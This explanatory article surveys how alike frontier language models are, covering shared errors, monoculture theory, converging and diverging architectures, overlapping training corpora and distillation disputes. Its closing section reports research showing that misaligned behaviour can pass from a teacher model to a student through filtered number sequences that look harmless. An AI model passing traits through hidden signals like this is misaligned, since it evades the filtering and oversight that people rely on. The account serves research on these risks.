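# How similar frontier language models are: architecture, training data, internal representations and shared errors, 2020 to 2026

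## What it means for language models to be alike

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and many other developers train models and sell them as competing products. Researchers have begun to measure how much these models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, averaged over all pairs. Each question had four options, three of them wrong, so two models that picked wrong options at random would have agreed a third of the time.

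That number concerns only wrong answers to exam questions. Two models could give the same wrong answers and still differ in their design, the text they learned from, or the essays they would write on request. Knowing how a developer makes a model helps to distinguish these kinds of similarity.

### From blueprint to exam question

The developer begins with an architecture, the blueprint of a neural network. The network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes the result to the next layer. The arithmetic depends on the network's parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. The parameters start out random, so at first the network produces gibberish.

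In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text. The network predicts each next piece, and after every batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The developer therefore continues with post-training, which uses examples of instructions properly carried out, people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and specific tasks with expert annotations. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes the attractive alternative of having other language models write the annotations and score the outputs.

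A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. The Stanford leaderboard is called HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and the questions in the 60% result come from a benchmark called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. An invented example might ask which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and offer oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon as options. The model gives each option a probability, and the most likely one counts as its answer. Two models that both miss the question have each chosen oxygen, carbon dioxide or argon. Oxygen is the natural mistake, and two people who had never met might well both make it.

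### The layers of likeness

Models can be alike in design, meaning that their networks use the same kinds of layers in much the same arrangement. They can also be alike in training data, if they learned from the same web pages and books in pretraining, or from similar instructions and preferences afterwards. Outsiders can check the design of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For training data and the designs of closed models, they depend on what developers choose to publish.

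Models can also be compared by their internal representations. When a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the sentence's representation at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to compare these lists. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and makes a table for each, with one row per input and one column per artificial neuron. The order of neurons within a network is arbitrary, so the columns of the two tables need not line up. Most measures therefore ignore reordering. Many also ignore rotation, so two models count as the same if rotating one model's points, one per row, would make them match the other's.

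The remaining layers concern models' outputs. Errors are the easiest to study, since a researcher needs only the answers and an answer key, and can include models available only through a paid interface. Goel and colleagues chose to work with outputs partly for this reason. Free text has no answer key, so the researcher has to decide what counts as similar, and that choice can affect the result. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied programs that people submitted to data-science contests on Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026, as AI coding assistants spread quickly. He measured similarity in both surface wording and the approach the code takes, and argues that AI makes the wording of code more alike without necessarily doing the same to the ideas. He studied people's work rather than the output of different models, but the distinction between wording and ideas also applies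 when comparing models.

Models that are alike at one level, such as their outputs, can differ at another, such as how they work internally. For example, one small program might decide whether a sentence is a question by looking for a question mark, and another by looking for a verb in front of the subject. Both would classify "Is the train late?" as a question and "The train is late." as a statement, so they would match on every sentence in a test made up of such examples. They would disagree on "The train is late?", which only the first program would call a question. The reverse can also happen. If two programs reduced each sentence to the same pair of numbers, but one swapped yes and no in its last step, a comparison of those numbers would give a perfect similarity score even though the programs disagreed about every sentence.

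According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final step alone accounts for the difference. But models with similar outputs may still use dissimilar representations. Goel and colleagues, however, follow earlier work on image classifiers in treating shared mistakes as a proxy for shared inner mechanisms. This is reasonable, but the train example suggests that the proxy works only as well as the test questions distinguish one mechanism from another.

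Training on the same data also doesn't always lead to the same errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two causes of failure when several models learn from a single dataset. Some errors come only from chance in training, for instance in the random numbers that start it off, so two runs on identical data can fail on different inputs. Other errors come from the data. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to some unusual but qualified group, and a dataset holds 1,000 applicants. The probability that it contains nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, every model that learns from the dataset may reject the same qualified people, and only more data will help, because rerunning the training leaves the gap in place. With 5,000 applicants the probability falls below 1%.

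### Algorithmic monoculture

Interest in shared errors predates the current chatbots. In farming, a monoculture is land planted with a single crop, which a single pathogen can ruin. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied the term to cases in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even under normal conditions, and even when it is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. The usual worry had been that everyone would fail at once when conditions changed.

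In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, who makes independent mistakes, or with a common algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, so if both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee that has filled one of two posts and can either take its runner-up or meet again the next day to rank everyone afresh. They show that in natural models of ranking, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, either one's first choice is better on average than its second. Under that condition, the committee should meet again.

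If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own evaluator, who takes a fresh look at the candidates. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point the firm gains nothing by adopting the algorithm, but its rival's use of it already does harm, because a more accurate competitor who hires first leaves weaker candidates behind. Both firms would hire better people on average if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, and both will end up worse off than if neither used it.

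*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms rely on the same advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit the model. This result does not address the harm to an individual applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason, which Kleinberg and Raghavan mention but do not model.

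*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) focuses on applicants whom every employer rejects. It extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition of monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, to include different systems built in similar ways. This broader definition is the one that matters for models from rival companies. The paper's measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect all three to wrongly reject 0.8% of applicants. If all three wrongly reject 8% instead, the ratio is ten.

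Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with common parts fail the same people more often. On three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. The hypothesis held less well for systems built on one foundation model, a general model that others adapt to particular tasks, because the method of adaptation made a large difference. Training only a simple final step on top of the frozen model consistently gave more uniform outcomes than adjusting the whole model. They report that the mixed result surprised them. It is early evidence that systems with shared components do not necessarily behave alike.

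### Predictions about advanced AI

In 2020 homogeneity also became a topic in AI safety, where people had argued over how fast much more capable AI systems would arrive and how many organisations would be involved. The initial prediction was that these systems would be much alike. The reasoning was largely economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies and adapt them to new uses, and most other organisations will buy or license access. The few that do compete will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. If early systems help to build later ones, the later ones will be alike too.

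Critics replied that this conflated different things. Developers might well settle on the same learning algorithms and still produce different models, because someone always repeats an expensive training run after seeing it succeed, and because further training can turn a copy into more or less another model. One objection was that a forecaster who uses the word "homogeneous" should always say in what respect the systems will be alike.

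A later argument from machine-learning theory gave two reasons to expect larger models to be more alike. First, a network's predictions vary between training runs that use different samples of data and different random starting points, and as networks grow, this variation has tended to rise, peak and then shrink. Second, neural networks seem to favour simple solutions even before training begins, which would push separate runs towards similar ones. Both reasons concern repeated runs of essentially one recipe, so they apply less clearly to models from companies that use different data and post-training. Nor did anyone say how little variation would be enough to call two models alike. In 2020 there was little data with which to check these predictions.

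### Why raw agreement misleads

Two accurate models will often agree on a test because both are right, so frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that they are alike. If two unrelated models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right, and so give the same answer, on an average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions. Both will be wrong on another 1%, so they will match in being right or wrong on 82% of the test. The corresponding figure is 62.5% for two unrelated models with 75% accuracy and 50% for two with 50% accuracy.

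Accuracy on a given benchmark tends to rise from one generation of models to the next, and raw agreement will rise with it even if the models are no more closely related than before.

The usual remedy, which Goel and colleagues take over from the work on image classifiers, is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Write *a* and *b* for the two accuracies. The expected match is

*e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

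and if *o* is the match actually observed, the corrected score is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose two models match on 91% of a test. If each is 90% accurate, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. If each is only 50% accurate, the same 91% gives 0.82, which points to a much closer relationship.

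The score still counts two models as agreeing when one answers oxygen and the other answers argon, because both are wrong. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at the questions that both models miss and measuring how often they choose the same wrong option, which gives their 60% figure. Goel and colleagues built a new score, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), that compares the probabilities the models give to each option.

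Each of these corrections assumes something about how two unrelated models would behave. The formula above assumes that an independent model is right on a random subset of the questions, as though all questions were equally hard, and the one-third baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. The oxygen example casts doubt on the second assumption. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that independence has meaning only relative to a null model, which is the analyst's account of how much agreement to expect from unrelated systems. They add that whether models count as independent also depends on which models and questions the analyst includes. The same holds for free text, where there is no answer key to start from. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that responses can be homogeneous only by comparison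 with some reference set, since two replies to the same request will share a language and a topic whoever wrote them.

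## How similar the architectures are

Architecture is the easiest kind of similarity to check from outside, at least for open-weight models. Raschka (2026) logs new designs in *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* as developers release them. In a longer article, last updated in April 2026, he compared OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, and thought readers might be surprised at how similar the structures still were. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) concluded in September, in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, that designs are diversifying. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Tan and colleagues studied only attention, the part of the network where developers now differ most.

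This section uses GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, as the baseline for comparing architectures. Researchers can estimate how often two unrelated models would agree on exam answers by chance, but not how often they would share a design, because nobody knows how many workable designs exist.

### The parts of a layer

GPT-3 is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step then works on each token separately.

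The attention step computes three short lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. If the current token is "it", a high weight on "train" mixes information about the train into the list for "it". Several attention heads do this in parallel. In GPT-3, each head had its own keys and values, and the layers alternated between comparing a token with all earlier tokens and with a smaller, mostly nearby set.

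When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Grouped-query attention, which became the usual choice in open models after 2023, shrinks this cache by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's latent attention instead stores a compressed version of the keys and values.

GPT-3's feed-forward step widens each token's list of numbers, passes it through a smooth function called GELU, and narrows it again. Most later open models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which computes two lists and multiplies them number by number, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. If *g* and *u* are matching entries of the two lists, the result is *g* · σ(*g*) · *u*, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead computes 4 tanh(*g*/4)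 · σ(*g*) · 25 tanh(*u*/25). For small inputs this is almost exactly SwiGLU, while for large ones the tanh terms stop both factors from growing past fixed limits.

Expert routing changed the feed-forward step much more. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router picks a few of many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, to process each token. In Kimi K3, the router turns the token's list of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert. It adds a correction to each score to help spread tokens evenly among the experts, then selects the 16 highest. The layer compresses the list to 3,584 numbers, which the 16 experts process, and combines their results using the uncorrected scores as weights. Two more experts process the full list for every token. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, gives a total of 2.8 trillion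 parameters, of which 104 billion are active for a given token. Kimi K3 therefore has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about 60% as many per token.

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. GPT-3 used LayerNorm, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so 1 and 7 become −1 and 1. The newer RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, here 5, giving 0.2 and 1.4. It needs slightly less arithmetic, and Raschka lists it for the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and OLMo families as well as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Several developers now also normalise queries and keys. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explains that this keeps attention scores from growing so large that training breaks down.

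Attention as described so far ignores word order, so the layer needs a way to encode position. GPT-3 learned one list of numbers for each of its 2,048 positions and added it to the token's own list. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, only the difference between the angles matters, so position affects the score only through the distance *m* − *n*. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) lists rotary encoding for several open models, including Mixtral, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Ministral 3. In Google's Gemma 4, however, the full-attention layers rotate only part of each head, according to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026).

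In 2022 large models still differed in how they encoded position and in which activation function they used. Meta's OPT used learned position embeddings and an older activation function, the open model BLOOM lowered attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens, and Google's PaLM already combined rotary encoding with SwiGLU. In February 2023 Meta released Llama to researchers, with rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Most open models since then have used the same combination or something close to it.

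### GPT-3 beside four models of 2026

The table compares GPT-3 with four of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The attention entries are based on Tan and colleagues and the developers' reports, mainly DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

| | GPT-3 (2020) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention type | All earlier tokens, alternating with a mostly local pattern | Two kinds of compressed attention, one of them sparse | Sparse, over compressed keys and values | Three recurrent layers to one latent-attention layer | 60 sliding-window layers and 10 global ones |
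| Expert routing | None | Routed and shared experts | Mixture of experts | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | 8 of 384, none shared |
| Position encoding | Learned | Probably rotary | Probably rotary | Uncertain | Not listed |
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.6 trillion | 744 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.02 trillion |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 49 billion | 40 billion | 104 billion | 42 billion |
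| Context length (tokens) | 2,048 | 1 million | Not listed | 1 million | 1 million |

The entries for position encoding are partly inferred. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps DeepSeek-V3's settings wherever it does not specify a change, and DeepSeek-V3 used rotary encoding, as did GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 also used it, but this is weak evidence about Kimi K3, whose recurrent layers process tokens in order and so carry some information about position. Xiaomi's list of settings omits position encoding, and Tan and colleagues' comparison of leading models gives no context lengths.

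Unlike GPT-3 in 2020, all four of the newer models use expert routing, and they activate between 3% and 5.5% of their parameters for each token. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open-weight models as of 22 September 2026, and all but Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Developers still disagree about how many experts to have and whether some should process every token.

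### Where the designs part

The attention row shows the least agreement. Comparing every token with every earlier one takes a great deal of computation in long texts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A million-token context needs roughly a quarter of a million times as many comparisons as GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. The cache also grows, in proportion to the length. Developers have found several ways to reduce these demands.

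In 60 of the 70 layers of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a token can attend only to a sliding window of 128 tokens, while the other ten layers cover the whole text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges stored entries to reduce their number. Some layers then compare each query with a selected few of the merged entries and a small window of recent tokens. Other layers merge much more aggressively and compare each query with all the merged entries.

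Kimi K3 and the larger Qwen3.8 models rely mostly on linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. Linear-attention layers cannot look up individual earlier tokens, so both developers add one layer of ordinary attention for every three linear-attention layers. State-space models, such as the Mamba family, also keep a fixed-size summary but derive its updates from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Several hybrid models use state-space layers, but none of the eleven leading models do.

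By my count, five of the eleven models on Tan and colleagues' list use recurrent layers. Another five have no recurrent layers and use sparse, compressed or windowed attention. The remaining model, K2-Horizon, uses conventional full attention with grouped queries.

The report on that model, *K2-Horizon* (2026), ranks it first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks. This is the developer's own assessment, but it suggests that a model can compete without one of the newer kinds of attention.

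Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, also tracked how attention changed across 59 releases from 14 model families. They called a model hybrid if it combined different kinds of attention or memory. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to 22 September. One further release disclosed too little to classify. They chose the releases by hand, and several belong to the same family, so the counts may not represent the field. The list also starts too late to include GPT-3, which alternated between two attention patterns, so mixing patterns was not new in 2024, although adding recurrent layers is a larger change.

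The rise of hybrids can be read as partial agreement. Developers increasingly use layers that need little compute for most of the model and a few that need more for precise lookup, and all eleven leading models keep some way to retrieve individual tokens. Developers disagree about what the low-compute layers should be, and not all have settled on a design. MiniMax, for example, went from a hybrid with linear attention to full attention and then to a mixture of dense and sparse layers.

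### Counting borrowed code

Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026) comes closest to quantifying architectural similarity across releases. For each of 164 language-model architectures in Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of model code, he checked whether at least two of three core blocks (attention, feed-forward network and the decoder layer that joins them) came from another model's code.

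| Year added | Architectures | With at least two borrowed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| 2021 | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| 2022 | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2025 | 48 | 39 (81%) |
| 2026, to 13 November | 43 | 38 (88%) |

Llama was the most common source of borrowed blocks, supplying 80 of the 288. DeepSeek-V3 was second with 13. Türkoğlu also compared some well-known models with Llama line by line. The attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 adds two lines to Llama's and changes two others to normalise the queries and keys. It also adds an optional feature that is off by default.

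The jump after 2023 is partly an artefact of how the library's code is written. Around 2024 its maintainers made it normal to add a new model by editing the code of an existing one. Türkoğlu's data cannot show how much of the jump comes from this practice and how much from changes in the models' design. A few changed lines may also have a large effect on training, and the code contains nothing about a model's data or how it was trained.

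The yearly share he measures can also approach 100% even as attention designs become more varied. A model that borrows its feed-forward network and decoder layer but has entirely new attention still counts as borrowing two of its three blocks.

### Why designs spread, and what pushes them apart

Many of the shared parts were public well before they became standard. Türkoğlu dates sliding-window or sparse attention to papers from 2019 and 2020, gated feed-forward networks to 2020, and grouped-query attention to 2023. Developers also quickly adopt designs their rivals publish. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combines a version of it with Moonshot's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi K3 uses a gated form of DeepSeek's latent attention. In his log, Raschka describes Fireworks' Ember-1 as having inherited Kimi K3's architecture.

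Shared software reinforces this. A standard design runs immediately on libraries that engineers have already tuned for it, whereas a new one needs new code. For example, the recurrent layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not suit the usual method of reusing the cache between requests. According to its announcement of the model (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot contributed an implementation to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. This solved the problem for Moonshot and made the design easier for others to adopt.

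Developers also work with similar chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi all prepared their latest models to store many of their parameters as 4-bit numbers, and Moonshot said it chose its format for broad hardware compatibility. Staff who change employers presumably bring designs with them too, though the code doesn't show this.

Developers probably also keep to similar architectures out of caution. Türkoğlu cites experiments by Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared implementation and found that most did not improve performance. Of the 40 technical reports he sampled, 28 claimed something new in the architecture or training, but only 19 of their 73 claims came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the new part. A developer about to pay for a large training run therefore has good reason to prefer parts that have already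 worked in somebody else's model.

Architectures diverge mainly because long contexts require so much computation and memory. Models that reason at length and agents that work through many files process far more text than a chatbot did in 2020. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, even though V4-Pro activates more parameters. For Xiaomi's previous generation, *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) puts the cache at about one seventh of what full attention would require. The layer counts of V2.6-Pro illustrate how a reduction like this arises, because only 10 of its 70 layers are global and those layers hold nearly all of the cache in a long text.

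Savings this large can justify writing new software, and the search for them has also led to some unusual designs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network with 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers, in which most of the user's prompt skips the full decoder computation. The network activates 8 billion parameters per token while processing the prompt and 16 billion while writing its response.

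### What is known about the closed models

All this evidence comes from models whose developers disclose their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their leading systems. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a transformer-style model but withheld its size and other architectural details. In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google confirmed that the model was a transformer with a mixture of experts but did not give the number of experts or parameters. Anthropic has published long accounts of how it tests Claude models but very little about how it builds the networks.

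The companies' open-weight models are some evidence of how their flagship models are designed, though a company can design the two differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 according to *GPT Architecture Evolution*, use the same normalisation as Llama. Google's Gemma 4 uses a variant of rotary encoding.

It is reasonable to infer that the leading closed models use expert routing, since their developers face the same costs as everyone else and Google has confirmed it for Gemini. Their attention designs are much harder to infer, because the open models show that several quite different designs work. This uncertainty matters for any claim about the frontier, because closed models lead it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it acknowledged that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

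### More alike until about 2024, then divided over attention

Open-weight models grew more alike in design between 2020 and about 2024. Rotary encoding, gated feed-forward networks and RMSNorm replaced a range of alternatives, and mixture-of-experts routing has since become nearly universal among the largest models. Attention mechanisms have diverged since 2024, and by September 2026 they differed more among the leading open models than they had among Llama-style models in 2023.

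The models of 2026 are more alike than those of 2020 when compared part by part. The case that they are less alike rests on attention alone, but attention determines how a model uses its input text. No study has settled how much weight attention deserves against the other parts, so it remains unclear whether the models are more alike overall. Only comparing the models' answers can show whether such differences change the mistakes they make. Too little is public about the closed models to say whether they have become more or less alike.

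## Shared training data, distillation and post-training

Two models with different attention layers may still have learned from the same text. Measurements of overlap between two corpora, or collections of training text, start at zero because the corpora could in principle share nothing. In practice some overlap is unavoidable, because every developer wants to use the same English Wikipedia.

### One crawl behind many corpora

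OpenAI described GPT-3's training data in its 2020 paper on the model. The largest source was Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered down to about 410 billion tokens. It added 19 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 67 billion from two collections of books and 3 billion from Wikipedia. During training, GPT-3 went through the Wikipedia text more than three times but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text.

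The Allen Institute for AI documents its data in similar detail. The table compares GPT-3's mix with the main pretraining mixes of OLMo 2 and its successor Olmo 3, as the institute described them in 2025.

| Share of pretraining text | GPT-3 | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Common Crawl pages | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Books | 16% | Not listed | Not listed |
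| Academic papers | Not listed | 2% | 14% |
| Code | Not listed | 2% | 7% |
| Mathematics | Not listed | 1% | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Papers and code have replaced books in training data, but Common Crawl is still the main source. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list nine open corpora that start from it, including C4, the Pile, FineWeb and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, and add that the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM also come from it. The teams behind these corpora compete on filtering, but a filter cannot recover a page that the crawler never fetched, so a gap in Common Crawl becomes a gap in everything made from it. Cohen and colleagues' analysis suggests that such gaps can make separately trained models fail on the same inputs.

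In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) measured how much training corpora in the same language overlap. They pooled seven Arabic corpora and cut every document into overlapping runs of five characters. They counted two documents as near-duplicates if the estimated share of runs they had in common exceeded 0.8. Keeping one copy of each document reduced the pool by 41%, from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion. The reduction was 45% for Turkish and 42% for Hindi. About 30% of the remaining Arabic text had appeared in at least two of the corpora.

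These figures somewhat overstate how often independent teams choose the same pages. CulturaX was made partly from a multilingual version of C4, another of the seven corpora, so the 9 billion tokens they share are to be expected. Removing duplicates from pooled corpora also removes any repeats within a single corpus. For English, Alrashed and Orabona cite an earlier comparison that found significant shared content between FineWeb and RefinedWeb.

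The overlapping text also seems to be better than average. Alrashed and Orabona trained one small model only on Arabic text that at least two corpora had kept, and it scored 0.161 on their tests, against 0.154 for a model trained on the best single corpus. If this holds elsewhere, developers who improve their filters will tend to keep more of the same documents. But the best single corpus was also one of the most distinctive, with 94% of its documents surviving deduplication, so good text doesn't always appear in more than one corpus.

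The overlap between corpora also depends on where a team collects its text. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a crawl of German academic websites in which roughly nine in ten documents had no match in three German reference corpora.

### Synthetic text and declared teachers

Developers also train on text that models generate for training. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, mostly web pages that a model rewrote in another form. According to Microsoft's December 2024 report on Phi-4, synthetic text made up 40% of the model's pretraining mix and rewritten web text another 15%. The report also says that earlier Phi models largely distilled the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.

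Training on synthetic text can make two developers' models more alike if both use the same generator, because both models will pick up its phrasing and factual mistakes. If each developer uses its own previous model as the generator instead, their models may become less alike.

Some developers openly build on a competitor's model. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on text from its reasoning model R1, and released them under names that include both teacher and student. The Allen Institute's Tulu 3 is Llama 3.1 with the institute's own post-training. Public disclosures can't be complete, though, since Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a Writer model that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them.

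### Training on a rival's outputs

Training on a competitor's answers without permission is much more contentious. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a US House committee in February 2026 and claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Semafor reported that OpenAI's letter to Congress listed the warning signs it looks for, including users who score the model's responses or try to extract its reasoning.

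In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It cited IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata that it traced to specific researchers. Anthropic came closest to linking the traffic to a particular product in the MiniMax case. It said it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three laboratories had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

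By September, Anthropic's allegations had grown to cover seven Chinese laboratories and more than 151 million exchanges between May and July from Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately comment. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July and linked its core to people associated with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that the related activity involved more than 15,000 users and that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Google has reported more distillation attempts in the last quarter of 2025 without naming anyone, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

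A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the US distillation allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had made the reverse accusation in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

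Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard distillation claims are to check. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make it, but *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence of this and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). In October, anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. None of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment (The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*).

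The accusers have commercial reasons to complain, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. Still, account records are good evidence of who sent the requests, and I think some of these laboratories probably trained on Claude's answers. The records are much weaker evidence of how similar the resulting models are. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 151 billion tokens. That is about 4% as many as in OLMo 2's pretraining data, but it is a lot of text for post-training. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, so any resemblance should be strongest in those skills.

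### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transmit traits that people cannot see in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher model to prefer owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that was not a plain number sequence. They then trained a student on the result. The student began as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

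Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave badly in other areas too. They had it write number sequences, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

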